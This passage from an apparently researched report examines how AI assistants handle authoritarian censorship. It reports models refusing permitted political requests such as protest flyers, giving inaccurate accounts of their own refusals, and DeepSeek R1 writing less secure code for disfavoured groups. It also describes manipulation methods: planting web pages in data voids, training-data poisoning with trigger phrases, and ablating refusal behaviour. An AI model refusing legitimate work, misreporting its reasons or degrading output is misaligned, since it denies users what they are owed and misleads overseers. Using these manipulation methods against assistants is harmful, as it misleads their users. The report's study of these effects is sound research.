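| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 23% | 24% |
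| Gemini 3 Flash | Google | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | xAI | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.2 refused nearly a quarter of requests regardless of where the target was, so a cautious model does not have to protect some rulers more than others.

When models did give opinions, they were less favorable to restrictive governments than the refusals might suggest. Models were more likely to tell users to support permissive governments. They were also more likely to advise against protesting in restrictive countries, but mostly because it was dangerous. Of the 232 replies that said there was no good reason to protest against a restrictive government, 57% mentioned risk in their reasoning, compared with 12% of the 145 such replies about permissive governments.

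### Three possible causes

The Board could not establish why the models behaved this way, but it suspects a combination of causes. The main candidates are the training data, legal caution and general safety rules.

Training data could produce the gap without anyone deciding on it. A model that has read many pages in which criticism of the Thai king leads to prison may learn to associate the subject with danger and avoid it. Taiwan offers some support for this idea. It is a free country with strong protection for speech, but it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of requests for criticism about Taiwan and 7.5% of those about the other four permissive places. Taiwan's own laws cannot explain this, whereas the large body of writing that treats Taiwan as a dangerous subject might. (The Board's table on Taiwan seems to have mixed up the rows of several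 other models, since they do not match the totals elsewhere in its report, but Claude Sonnet 4's figures do.)

Some refusals suggest legal caution, meaning that a developer taught its model to respect foreign speech laws to avoid trouble. Gemini 3 Pro refused all five requests for a flyer about the king of Cambodia, and its reasoning mentioned laws against insulting the monarch in almost all the requests about the Thai and Cambodian monarchs. Llama 4 Maverick replied that criticism of leaders could be illegal in China. But a model's account of its own behaviour is unreliable, as the Board stresses. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes said it would not make protest material about any political leader, but it made such material every time for Donald Trump and King Charles.

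Other results suggest that legal caution is not the whole explanation. Google made both Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, so a company policy of respecting foreign speech laws should have affected both. Turkey took Grok's developer to court over the assistant's insults only eight months before the test, yet Grok refused none of the requests for criticism, and Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick produced every flyer requested about Erdoğan.

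General safety rules probably explain much of this pattern. Developers train models not to help with things that might get people hurt, and making a protest flyer in Saudi Arabia could get someone hurt. A model that applies this rule regardless of where the user is would refuse more often for countries that punish dissent. This would also explain why models generally refused flyers more often than limericks, since a flyer brings people into the street. Nicolas Suzor, a law professor and Board member who worked on the test, writes in *An Export We Don't Want* that inadequate checking by companies could explain many of the effects without any deliberate censorship.

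The cause of the gap makes no difference to a protest organiser, but it matters for forecasting. If safety rules are responsible, developers could correct the gap once they noticed it, and authoritarian governments would have no special power over it. If developers are responding to legal risk, governments can widen the gap by increasing that risk.

### Obedience before the order

A company engages in anticipatory compliance when it refuses content that a state dislikes before the state orders it to. Russian media firms did this when they removed anti-regime advertisements without instructions. The Oversight Board's results would be consistent with AI developers doing the same, though they do not prove it.

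Some simple arithmetic shows why a developer might comply early. Its expected loss from answering critical questions is:

expected loss = chance of punishment × value of the market

Suppose a foreign developer earns $40 million a year in a country and sees a 5% chance each year that answers critical of the government will lead to a block that costs it a year's revenue. The expected loss is $2 million a year. If refusing to give those answers would drive away customers worth only $200,000 a year, a company that cares only about money will refuse. These figures are invented, but the expected loss from a block probably exceeds the loss from refusing in many markets, because few people buy an assistant to satirise a ruler.

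The state can increase a company's expected loss from punishment without contacting the company. A law vague enough to cover almost any criticism makes punishment more likely, and so does a single well-publicised case against a rival. If the company responds by censoring its own assistant, it takes the blame for an unhelpful product, and the state does not have to write a list of forbidden answers, which could leak, or block a popular service, which would annoy its citizens.

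The same formula explains why Russia's threats achieve so little. If a developer earns nothing in the country, its expected loss is zero, however likely punishment is. The formula leaves out damage to the developer's reputation at home and fear for its local staff, who could go to prison over an assistant's answer.

Anticipatory compliance could also affect people in more countries than a government order would. When a government demanded the removal of a post, a social media company could hide it in that country alone, but a developer that builds its caution into post-training changes the model for everyone who uses it, including people in free countries. The Board gives the example of people in Brisbane who want to protest against events in China or Saudi Arabia. Their protest is legal, and neither government could order an Australian printer to turn them away, but several of the models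 would refuse to make a flyer for it.

Outsiders will find it hard to detect refusals that no government has requested. The Board recommends that developers publish government requests that affect their models and tell users when a legal restriction has shaped an answer. Both measures would expose orders like the one OpenAI might receive from the UAE, but not these refusals, because there would be no request to publish. Researchers would have to look for changes in a model's answers after a country passes a new law, and compare developers that do business there with those that do not. The Board's test covered only one point in time, so it could do neither.

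Democracies may push developers the other way. In July 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed policy against AI companies that secretly train models to give ideologically distorted answers to factual questions. Calvert notes that all but one of the agency's examples were hypothetical, and he finds the Oversight Board's evidence more serious. If the agency adopted the policy and applied it to foreign pressure, a developer that quietly softened its account of a foreign ruler would risk punishment at home as well as abroad. The proposal would do less about open refusals, because users can see them.

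## The case that assistants will weaken state control

Cameron Berg, who founded a nonprofit that studies AI cognition, expects the Chinese government to fail to control what assistants tell people. He made his case in a 2026 *Wall Street Journal* opinion piece, "AI Is Bound to Subvert Communism".

An assistant's open-ended answers are harder to censor than posts. Users can phrase a question however they like, then doubt the answer, ask for evidence or point out a contradiction, and no list of forbidden words covers every such conversation. According to Rosen (2026), in *Our AI Race with China*, Berg argued that Beijing has struggled to keep even its own censored chatbots in line with party ideology.

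Models also hold knowledge that a state would like to remove, and post-training that teaches them to withhold it does not necessarily erase it. Berg cites European researchers who removed the censorship from a DeepSeek model and found that it answered freely on every topic Beijing had tried to suppress. He thinks American models would be even more potent if Chinese people could use them, because each user would have "a personal tutor in open inquiry".

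The American think tank R Street Institute's commentary on Berg's piece, *AI, free speech, and America's real advantage over China*, adds that censorship makes the product worse, because a model that learns to lie or dodge on forbidden subjects becomes less trustworthy on other subjects too. If Berg and R Street are right, China can't make its assistants obedient without making them worse.

### Filters that catch too much and too little

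China's regulators already measure whether an assistant refuses too many questions as well as too few. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard in force since November 2025, directs developers to build two banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the assistant must refuse and one of questions it must not. Testers draw at least 300 questions from each bank, and the assistant should refuse at least 95% of the forbidden ones and at most 5% of the permitted ones. The permitted questions have to cover subjects including China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a developer cannot pass by refusing everything that sounds political.

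An assistant could meet both limits and still make many mistakes. Suppose it receives 100,000 questions a day about Chinese politics, history and culture, and the regulator would want it to refuse 5,000 of them. At exactly the permitted limits:

forbidden questions refused = 95% × 5,000 = 4,750

forbidden questions answered = 5% × 5,000 = 250

harmless questions refused = 5% × 95,000 = 4,750

Half of the refused questions would be harmless, and 250 forbidden answers a day would still get out. A stricter filter would block more of those answers but also refuse more harmless questions.

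*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026), an article in the *Journal of Democracy*, argues that any government relying on predictive software faces an unavoidable dilemma. If officials set the threshold for action low, they punish harmless people and provoke a backlash, but if they set it high, they miss real threats. On this account, China has swung between tightening control and abruptly loosening it.

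An overly strict filter probably explains why Pan lost her Great Wall plans when her conversation with DeepSeek turned to Mao Zedong, even though nothing she wanted to know was political. She told Truex that nobody knows how often this happens in the companies' own apps or the many products that other developers build on Chinese open-weight models.

Chinese models also bring Beijing's politics into answers about other countries. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from CEIAS, a Slovak think tank that studies Asia, reports a test of four Chinese models in April 2026. The researcher asked each model the same 40 questions, on subjects from food to surveillance, about 36 countries and Taiwan. When he asked how Australia views the international order, Moonshot's Kimi wrote one sentence about Australia and then said that China, under the Communist Party, upholds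 peaceful development.

Another AI model, Claude, scored how far each answer strayed from the country in the question. In 551 of the 5,760 English answers, material about China replaced much or all of the answer. Answers about cuisine, geography or education stayed on topic, except those about Taiwan. Alibaba's Qwen began its answer about Taiwan's national cuisine with the claim that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China. On the ten most sensitive topics, the language of the question made a large difference for every model except Qwen.

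| Model | Answers that China took over, in English | In Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | About 14% | About 14% |

The test has weaknesses. The researcher asked each model each question only once, and he reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to various providers, some of which may add their own instructions. People who use the companies' apps might see different answers. But the pattern fits the incentives in the Chinese standard. Reciting party slogans is not a refusal, so it probably would not count against the 5% limit. Developers also seem to write the permitted questions themselves, according to CEIAS, and have no obvious reason to include one about Australian foreign policy.

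The controls also miss things, as Berg says. In early 2024, ChinaTalk asked four Chinese chatbots whether China has the rule of law, in which the law binds the government, or only rule by law, in which the government uses the law as a tool. On BaiChuan's official website, its chatbot replied in Chinese that China is a socialist country ruled by law, with independent courts. In English, on the same website, it explained the difference correctly and said that China has rule by law.

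Such leaks are embarrassing, but a government can tolerate them. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* points out that effective control does not require making forbidden information completely inaccessible. Few people will ask an assistant the same question in two languages, and those who do are probably suspicious already. Berg is right that open-ended answers are harder to censor than posts, but that does not mean a government needs to censor them perfectly.

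### What censorship costs the model

Chinese models do ordinary work well, which suggests that censorship has not damaged their general abilities. Noema's *China's Open AI Models Are Advancing Its Global Soft Power* quotes David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, calling GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, "as good as the currently available models from OpenAI and Anthropic". Sacks was warning about Chinese competition, which may have coloured his judgement, but Roberts and Pan also told Truex that Chinese models perform very well on science and most other tasks.

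One reason is that most tasks never touch a forbidden subject. Another is that the Chinese government lets developers use a wide range of text. Under the national standard, they may train on foreign data if they combine it reasonably with domestic data. They have to reject a source only if more than 5% of a sample from it is illegal or "unhealthy", and they filter the sources they keep. A model can therefore learn chemistry, programming and a good deal of politics from foreign pages before post-training teaches it what not to say. This also helps explain why the European researchers found so much knowledge left in DeepSeek's model.

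The best evidence that the damage spreads comes from computer code. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the American security company CrowdStrike reports giving DeepSeek's R1 model 50 programming tasks with varying descriptions of the customer that were irrelevant to the work. It ran each task five times with each of 121 descriptions, producing 250 programs per description. With no description, 19% of R1's programs had serious security flaws. When the customer was described as running industrial control systems in Tibet, 27.2% did.

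CrowdStrike describes the increase as almost 50%, or about 20 more unsafe programs in 250. Comparing 121 descriptions will produce some differences by chance, perhaps six at the usual statistical threshold. But chance is unlikely to explain why mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong all made the code significantly less secure.

R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always fulfilled them. In some of these cases, it first wrote a detailed plan for the program and then replied that it could not help. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded model without the filters in DeepSeek's app, so the refusals must come from the model itself.

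Nobody has established why the code got worse. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write unsafe programs for particular groups. It suspects that training the model to support the party's values inadvertently taught it to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with bad things, and that this association made its code worse. The idea is plausible, because other researchers have found that narrow training can change a model's behaviour on other tasks. But CrowdStrike did not test it, and R1 dates from January 2025.

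Lawyers may notice an assistant's censorship more than programmers do. Roberts has used DeepSeek to analyse Chinese legal documents, and says it refused some and got others wrong. Politics is hard to avoid in law, history, journalism and the study of foreign countries, but staff at a hospital or a car factory would rarely notice the censorship.

To make its AI politically safe, a state therefore has to make it worse at some tasks, but not at most. The Chinese government seems to have accepted this loss in quality. The loss is also smaller for foreign customers than for Chinese ones, if GLM-5's scores in the two languages are a guide.

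### Taking the censorship out

China's leading companies publish many of their models as open weights, so other people can remove the controls built into them. Pan considers this one of the better reasons for optimism. Anyone with the skill can train such a model further, or use ablation, a technique that finds the part of a model's internal calculations associated with a behaviour such as refusing and switches it off. The European researchers whom Berg cites show that DeepSeek's censorship can be removed.

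An ordinary person in China would find this much harder. The full version of R1 has 671 billion parameters. Even if each takes up only half a byte, the model needs about 335 gigabytes of memory, ten times as much as a good laptop has. Developers have made smaller versions by training older models on R1's answers. One has 70 billion parameters and would fit in about 35 gigabytes, which an expensive home computer can manage. But when CrowdStrike tested that version, it often showed even stronger political biases than the original.

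Someone else could alter a model and share it. But China blocks Hugging Face, the main site where people share altered models, so a Chinese user has to get past the firewall to download one. Anyone who can do that can also reach ChatGPT, which is easier to use and needs no special computer.

China's national standard also covers assistants that run offline on phones and laptops. Under the standard, a company offering one should have the user activate it through official channels, check its answers against a list of keywords on the device, and keep safety logs that the device can upload when it reconnects. The rules don't cover a model that a hobbyist downloads, but far more people will use the assistant that came with their phone.

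Open weights matter most outside China. An exile newspaper could adapt a Chinese model, remove its political censorship and offer it to readers on a website, which the Chinese government would then have to block along with other foreign sites.

### The censor's blind spot

Censorship may harm the software that governments use to watch their citizens more than it harms the assistants those citizens use. Eddie Yang, a political scientist at Purdue University, calls this the authoritarian data problem.

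Platforms train censorship software to recognise sensitive posts by giving it examples they have collected and marked. Under heavy repression, people stop writing sensitive posts, so the software has fewer examples to learn from and gets worse. Platforms can keep the posts they delete, so the missing examples are mostly posts that people never dared to write. Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023) discusses Yang's research and notes that the data show what Chinese citizens are prepared to say in public, not what they believe.

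Yang tested the argument in an experiment using censorship data from China. The program's accuracy fell as repression increased, and fell furthest during political crises, when people suddenly write things they had kept to themselves. Adding more data of the same kind did not easily solve the problem. Roberts argues that if a government uses its own censored AI to decide which posts are sensitive, the software will work well in quiet times but fail during crises, when the government most needs it.

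A government can fill part of the gap in its data by training censorship software on what people in democracies write when they argue about politics in public. Yang notes the irony that open societies could make repression more efficient in closed ones. *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, by Yang and Roberts, describes data flowing in both directions, with censored text from authoritarian states also affecting the models that democracies build.

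Nathan Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator, doubts that foreign data helps China's censors much. His essay for the Carnegie Endowment, *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026), is an argument, not a study, and it covers how Chinese platforms moderate posts and messages, not assistants. Law points out that people on Weibo write in puns, homophones and allusions that rarely appear on X or Facebook, and that foreign workers hired to label such posts would not understand them. He advises Chinese people on Western platforms to write as plainly as possible, so that they do not give the censors examples of coded language.

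Law's own leading example shows how well the system can work. In September 2025, microphones at a military parade in Beijing picked up Xi and Putin discussing organ transplants and whether people might live to 150. Talk of "150 years old" rose on Chinese platforms before censors suppressed it. One WeChat user said that a joke he sent a colleague about Xi and immortality stayed visible on his computer but disappeared from his phone, and that the colleague never received it.

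The censors took some time to catch up with a phrase that was new to them. Such a delay matters little when the subject is a leader's hopes of a long life, but it could matter a great deal in the first hours of a protest. Law recalls the demonstrators of 2022 who held up blank sheets of paper, a form of dissent the government was slow to respond to.

Platforms still employ people to make the final decision on ambiguous posts, so AI has not removed the expense of censorship. Law cites an estimate by a Taiwanese defence institute that China spent 1,331.7 billion yuan (about $198.5 billion) on "stability maintenance" in 2019, more than its official military budget of 1,189.9 billion yuan. That figure covers public security in general, not just censorship, so it does not show that censorship itself is hard to afford.

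Modern language models may also have narrowed the gap that Yang measured. His research appeared in 2023, and a censor no longer needs thousands of examples of each new offence. An official can describe a forbidden topic to a model in a sentence and ask it to find posts about it, including puns. The model will do this badly if its developer has removed the relevant knowledge, but a security ministry does not have to use the public version. It can take an open-weight model, Chinese or foreign, and undo the political training, just as a dissident could. The gap is probably real but temporary in any single crisis.

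Pan adds that Chinese officials have long accepted many mistaken punishments to miss as few real opponents as possible. This worked until the Covid lockdowns of 2022, when controls disrupted daily life for much of the population and people protested. Roberts suggests that if AI made repression more accurate, fewer innocent people would suffer from it, but the backlash that limits it might also weaken.

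### Whether people look beyond the approved assistant

Berg's argument holds only if people ask political questions and ask them of an assistant that will answer. Most of the students in Chen and Yang's experiment did not read foreign news even when it was free. An assistant might reach more of them, because a student who uses ChatGPT for coursework already has it open when a political question comes to mind, whereas reading a newspaper requires a separate visit. But Waight and colleagues found that Chinese speakers' political requests to ChatGPT were more often for help with writing than for information or opinions.

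Russia has the most useful figures on what people choose. According to Mediascope, 55% of Russians over 12 used an AI service in September 2026 and 48% used Alice, so only about 7% used other AI services but not Alice. DeepSeek reached 11%, which means at least 4% used both DeepSeek and Alice. That is more than a third of DeepSeek's Russian users.

These people can compare a domestic answer with a foreign one, though the figures do not show whether they do. Some may have used Alice only to play a song or check the weather. DeepSeek is also a limited alternative because it censors for Beijing, but it has been franker about Russian politics than the Russian assistants.

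American assistants are harder for Russians to reach. Most of the popular ones do not work from Russian internet addresses, so people typically use VPNs, according to T-invariant, and getting round the blocks is becoming more difficult. Traffic figures for Russia miss these users, because someone in Moscow who connects through Amsterdam appears in ChatGPT's traffic as a user in the Netherlands. Estimates that put ChatGPT's Russian audience far behind Alice's may therefore undercount ChatGPT's users.

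Fear also affects which questions people ask and where. T-invariant reports that Russian companies store conversations, that users usually register, that the police have access to the servers of Yandex and Sber, and that people already avoid subjects they think are risky. The March draft of Russia's AI law would have required people to use AI only for lawful purposes and not to bypass a model's built-in controls, and T-invariant warned that ordinary users might break such a rule without knowing it. The law passed in July creates no new offences, but the companies still have the conversations. People who worry about this can take sensitive questions to a foreign assistant or not ask them at all, and usage figures don't show how many do each.

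In China, the official count of more than 700 million users is little guide to the use of foreign assistants, because people who use a blocked service have reason not to admit it in a survey, especially one run by a government body. When China blocked Instagram, millions of people there installed VPNs to keep using it. Far fewer used ChatGPT before China blocked it, and domestic assistants can now do most of the same tasks.

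Iran is the hardest of the three to judge. Its government blocks many foreign platforms and many Iranians use VPNs, so counts of visitors by country miss much of their online activity. Traffic figures alone are not enough to estimate confidently how many Iranians use foreign assistants or what they ask them.

We would learn more from repeating Chen and Yang's experiment with a foreign assistant in place of foreign newspapers, and recording what people ask it, than from surveys of how much people use or trust assistants.

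People who did reach an American assistant would find it somewhat less open than the tutor Berg describes. Osmonbekov presents evidence that American models give answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English, and that several refuse to criticise leaders in countries that restrict speech. However, Chinese models refused far more political questions than American ones did in Pan and Xu's tests.

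### Why Roberts and Pan expect both

After reading Berg's piece, Roberts told Truex that people had said much the same about social media. She said "it was both", because protesters used it to organise and governments used it to repress, and the result depended on which side was using it better at the time. She expects AI to follow the same course as each side adapts to the other.

Pan doubts that any technology inherently favours citizens or governments. She thinks the effect depends on how the technology changes the way people produce and find information, and she says nobody yet knows this for AI. A government might use a model to sort through what citizens write, but the same models let citizens and everyone else write far more, which could make the sorting harder. She does not know which effect will be larger.

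R Street's commentary looks further back, to the influence of American entertainment during the Cold War. It mentions a documentary that gave the television series *Dallas* some credit for toppling communism in Romania, though R Street concedes that much larger forces were at work. In East Germany, however, Kern and Hainmueller found that young people who could watch Western programmes were more content with the regime. An assistant that helps people with homework, code and tax forms could have the same effect, even if it is foreign and uncensored.

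Unlike social media posts, conversations with assistants are private, which also favours the state. According to *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, information threatens an authoritarian government when it creates shared expectations that let people act together. A popular post does this because its readers can see how many others have read it. But a thousand people might each learn from ChatGPT about a protest in another city without knowing that the others had.

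Roberts suggests that assistants might also help citizens by doing some of the work of independent organisations. These organisations used to gather evidence and bring complaints against officials in China, but the state has largely crushed them over the past 15 to 20 years. A few people with several AI agents could search millions of government documents for signs of corruption, or prepare a case against a local authority, without holding meetings that the police could raid.

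DeepSeek's trouble with Chinese legal documents is an obstacle, so people who want to do this work would need a foreign assistant or an open-weight model without the political training. They would still have to bring their evidence to a court that the party controls. If they succeeded, the central government might not mind, since a well-documented case against a county government would give it better information about its local officials.

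## Whether planted text changes what assistants say

Chinese state media seem to have influenced language models without trying to, but a Russian operation may be trying to influence them. The Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material, publishes millions of articles a year and has almost no readers. If it has changed what assistants say, other states could cheaply do the same to foreign assistants that they cannot regulate. Researchers who tested assistants in 2025 reached very different conclusions about whether the network has had this effect.

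### A news network without readers

The French agency Viginum, which monitors foreign digital interference, exposed the Pravda network in February 2024 and traced it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea, according to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). The network's sites only republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels, automatically translated into dozens of languages.

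The standard estimate of the network's output comes from *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025), a report by the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit. The report counted 97 sites and recorded what ten of them, picked at random, published in 48 hours. The site for Guinea-Bissau published three articles and the Serbian-language site 1,112. Extrapolating to all 97 sites gave about 20,000 articles every two days, or more than 3.6 million a year. The figure is rough because the Serbian site published over half the articles in the sample. It is probably also too low, because the sample left out the site aimed at the United States, which published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, more than the ten sampled sites combined.

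Hardly anyone reads the network's sites. The American site had 955 visits in December 2024, and the average visit lasted 29 seconds. Its Telegram channels had a median of eight subscribers. The sites have no search function, their pages often fail to scroll, and the translations contain obvious errors. The American Sunlight Project concluded that the sites' most likely audience was the automated programs that collect text for search engines and language models, and called the technique "LLM grooming".

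That conclusion rests on circumstantial evidence. The American Sunlight Project also suggested that the network might be saturating the web so that other sites quote it, or repeating claims from several sources to make them more believable. *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, supports the saturation explanation, since links to the network had reached Wikipedia, which people read and models draw on. It is also unclear whether the network predates ChatGPT. The American Sunlight Project dates the network to February 2023, three months after ChatGPT's launch, but NewsGuard dates it to April 2022.

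John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who works as a propagandist in Moscow, told a round table in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". His remark doesn't show that the network's owners had the same plan.

### Three audits of 2025 assistants

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published the audit that made the network widely known. Its analysts took 15 false claims that the network had spread and put each to ten assistants in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone who wanted to produce misinformation. One claim was that President Volodymyr Zelensky had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, which had never been available in Ukraine. There was no ban, but when the analysts asked why he had imposed it, six of the ten assistants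 treated it as a fact.

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) ran a smaller audit on 22 April 2025 and found little evidence of grooming. In *Talking points*, Maristany de las Casas (2025) of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism and disinformation, instead examined how often assistants cited Russian state media, sites linked to Russian intelligence, and other sources attributed to the Russian state.

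| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues | Maristany de las Casas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistants | Ten | ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Grok | ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok |
| Questions | 15 false claims, each put in three ways | 13 prompts, each put four times in each of two cities | 15 questions about the war in Ukraine, in five languages |
| Answers | 450 | 416 | 300 |
| What counted | Repeating the claim, even with a caution | Confirming the claim | Citing a source attributed to the Russian state |
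| Result | 33% | 5% | 18% |
| Links to the Pravda network | In 56 answers (12%) | In 34 answers (8%) | Two links |

### Why the results differ

The first two audits agree more closely than 33% and 5% suggest. Of the 13 prompts that Alyukov and colleagues used, five came from NewsGuard and five matched obscure stories on the Pravda sites. Those ten prompts produced all 34 answers that linked to the network. The other three prompts, about claims that reputable media had widely debunked, produced none. The rate for obscure claims was therefore:

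34 ÷ (10 prompts × 32 answers each) = 10.6%

That is close to NewsGuard's 12%. Both teams found that assistants sometimes pick up Pravda pages when someone asks about a story that few other outlets have covered.

The two studies differ mainly over what the assistants did with the claim. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a caveat urging caution, while Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed it. A third of NewsGuard's prompts were written as if by a propagandist, and some of these included instructions for getting round an assistant's safeguards. Alyukov and colleagues object that NewsGuard published neither its full prompts nor a coding scheme, so outsiders cannot rescore its answers by the stricter rule. NewsGuard sells AI developers data for blocking false claims, which gives it a commercial interest in the problem, though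 that doesn't make its count wrong.

Most of the 21 false answers in the smaller audit did not depend on the Pravda network. Only four cited a Pravda link as support. Gemini gave 14 of the false answers, but Copilot gave almost all the links to the network. Some of Gemini's errors may have come from other sites repeating the same stories, or from its tendency to accept a question's premise.

Developers may also have fixed some problems after NewsGuard published its report. In November 2025, the University of Technology Sydney described an informal retest in which ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two of the false claims NewsGuard had tested, including the one about Truth Social, and linked to fact-checkers (UTS, 2025). Publicity may have helped too, because a well-known false claim attracts articles that refute it, which assistants can then find.

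The 18% figure from Maristany de las Casas measures exposure to Russian sources, not false answers. An assistant can properly cite Russian state media when it explains Moscow's position. Assistants cited such sources in 11% of answers to neutral questions, compared with 24% when the user demanded material to support a pro-Russian view. The audit found only two links to the Pravda network in 300 answers, which suggests that established outlets such as RT, with its millions of visitors, reach assistants more often than the network's mass-produced copies do.

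### Data voids

Alyukov and colleagues argue that data voids explain the links to the network better than grooming does. Successful grooming should produce false claims on many subjects, but the links appeared only where reliable pages were scarce. When NewsGuard asked ten assistants about the massacre in Bucha, which journalists had covered extensively, all except DeepSeek correctly described it as a Russian atrocity (Sadeghi 2025, *AI and Data Voids*).

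Propagandists can also invent a topic that few other sources cover. In January 2025 Russian state media reported that a Danish F-16 instructor called Jepp Hansen had died in a strike on the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih. Denmark's defence command said that no such instructor existed. Before the story, searches for the name had found only an obscure 19th-century immigrant to America, so a search for the pilot found mostly Russian reports, and several assistants repeated them.

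Alyukov and colleagues doubt that the Pravda network exploits voids on purpose, because it copies pro-Kremlin stories whether or not Western media have covered the subject. But a network that republishes everything in dozens of languages will fill many voids even if its publisher doesn't intend it to, and the user gets the same answer either way.

Some gaps in reliable information close quickly. In November 2025 a site in the network claimed that investigators had found jewels stolen from the Louvre at the home of Timur Mindich, a friend of Zelensky. For *Taming the Machines*, Andreyeva asked four assistants in Russian whether this was true. Perplexity said it was, ChatGPT hedged, Grok expressed doubt and Gemini said the story was probably part of an information war. A week later Perplexity called it an unverified rumour. Even a week's delay would be useful to a government during an election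 or a military crisis.

### One page can be enough

The best controlled evidence on newer models concerns retrieval. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, invented 56 harmless false claims on subjects with little or no online coverage and published one web page for each. One page explained why small aircraft are always red, using the 2026 Singapore Airshow as its news story and an imaginary safety study as its evidence. They then asked ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar Pro short questions about the claims.

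The planted material appeared in 31% of the answers, and the assistants attached a warning to only 26.8% of the material they cited or used. Sceptical questions reduced the success rate only slightly, and the researchers found no large difference between the three assistants.

A page had to be visible to search engines to have any effect. The team put 20 pages on an established website and 21 on new sites that they submitted to Google. They put the other 15 on new sites and left search engines to find them unaided. The first 41 pages appeared in 42.3% of answers. Averaged over all 56 pages, that comes to 31%, which is the whole result, so the other 15 contributed practically nothing.

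The test conditions favoured the planted pages, because the questions contained the false claim's own terms and no other page contradicted it. For one claim, the team attached a silly story about a company that makes acrylic nails to a heavily covered subject, the Epstein files. The planted material appeared in only 11% of answers, though one case is weak evidence. The experiment also counted any appearance in an answer as a success, whether or not the assistant endorsed the claim.

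If a single page can fill a data void, the advantage of the Pravda network's 3.6 million articles is that they cover many voids at once, including ones nobody could have predicted.

### What reaches the training data

All of this concerns retrieval, where a developer can stop using a bad site within hours. False claims that a model learned in pretraining are harder to remove, because the developer may have to retrain the model.

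The network's pages have begun to reach Common Crawl, a web archive used as raw material for pretraining. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) shows that the archive held 37 English-language pages from the network in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Each monthly release contains roughly two billion items, so even all 40,000 pages in a single release would make up only 0.002% of it. By comparison, Waight and colleagues found official wording in 1.64% of Chinese pages in a public dataset.

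Planted text can reach the Common Crawl archive without a model learning it. DFRLab tested Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open-weight model from Meta, by giving it the opening of a known article and checking whether it could continue. The model reproduced almost word for word an RT article about supposed American biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine, which Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times in 2023. It could not reproduce anything from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although the archive held nearly 10,000 pages from that site. Meta may have filtered those pages out of the training data.

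The researchers could not test the Pravda network in the same way, because the model's training data ended in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles. DFRLab's conclusion that training data "has already been compromised" is true in the sense that the data contains propaganda, but a model that can recite an RT article will not necessarily tell users that the article is right.

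### Why a trigger is cheaper than a belief

DFRLab supports its warning with an October 2025 experiment by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025). The researchers trained models of several sizes on data that included a small number of planted documents in which gibberish followed a particular phrase. About 250 of these documents were enough to make every model produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, was trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest, but it needed no more planted documents.

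The result matters for security but provides little evidence about propaganda. A trigger phrase appears nowhere else in the training data, so the model learns about it only from the planted documents. A planted claim about Bucha has to outweigh thousands of independent articles, and their number grows with the corpus. The trigger also affects only people who type it, whereas a propagandist wants to reach people who ask ordinary questions.

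Experiments on false beliefs have needed much more text. *Layer of Truth*, a 2025 study of models that continue pretraining on false statements, reports, for example, that the models gave the false answer more than 55% of the time only when at least 90% of the new text was false. Beliefs changed abruptly, and when all the new text was false, a visible shift came after only about 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). So a model can learn a falsehood quickly if it is trained on little else, as Llama 2 was when Waight and colleagues finished its training with Chinese state news.

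In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) used a setup closer to ordinary training. They trained small models from scratch on web text in which between 0.001% and 0.1% of the tokens favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. The models came to prefer the favoured company. Post-training without any planted text then weakened the preference, especially in the larger models. The smallest model kept about 40% of the original effect, while one about ten times its size kept less than 15%.

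These quantities are shares of the corpus, so the amount of planted text grows with it. For a model trained on two trillion tokens:

0.001% of 2 trillion tokens = 20 million tokens

0.1% of 2 trillion tokens = 2 billion tokens

The 250 documents in the trigger experiment came to about 420,000 tokens. Planting a preference would take nearly 50 times as much text at the lowest share and nearly 5,000 times at the highest. Graf and colleagues did not train a large model, so the amount needed could be lower, especially if only the text about that subject counts.

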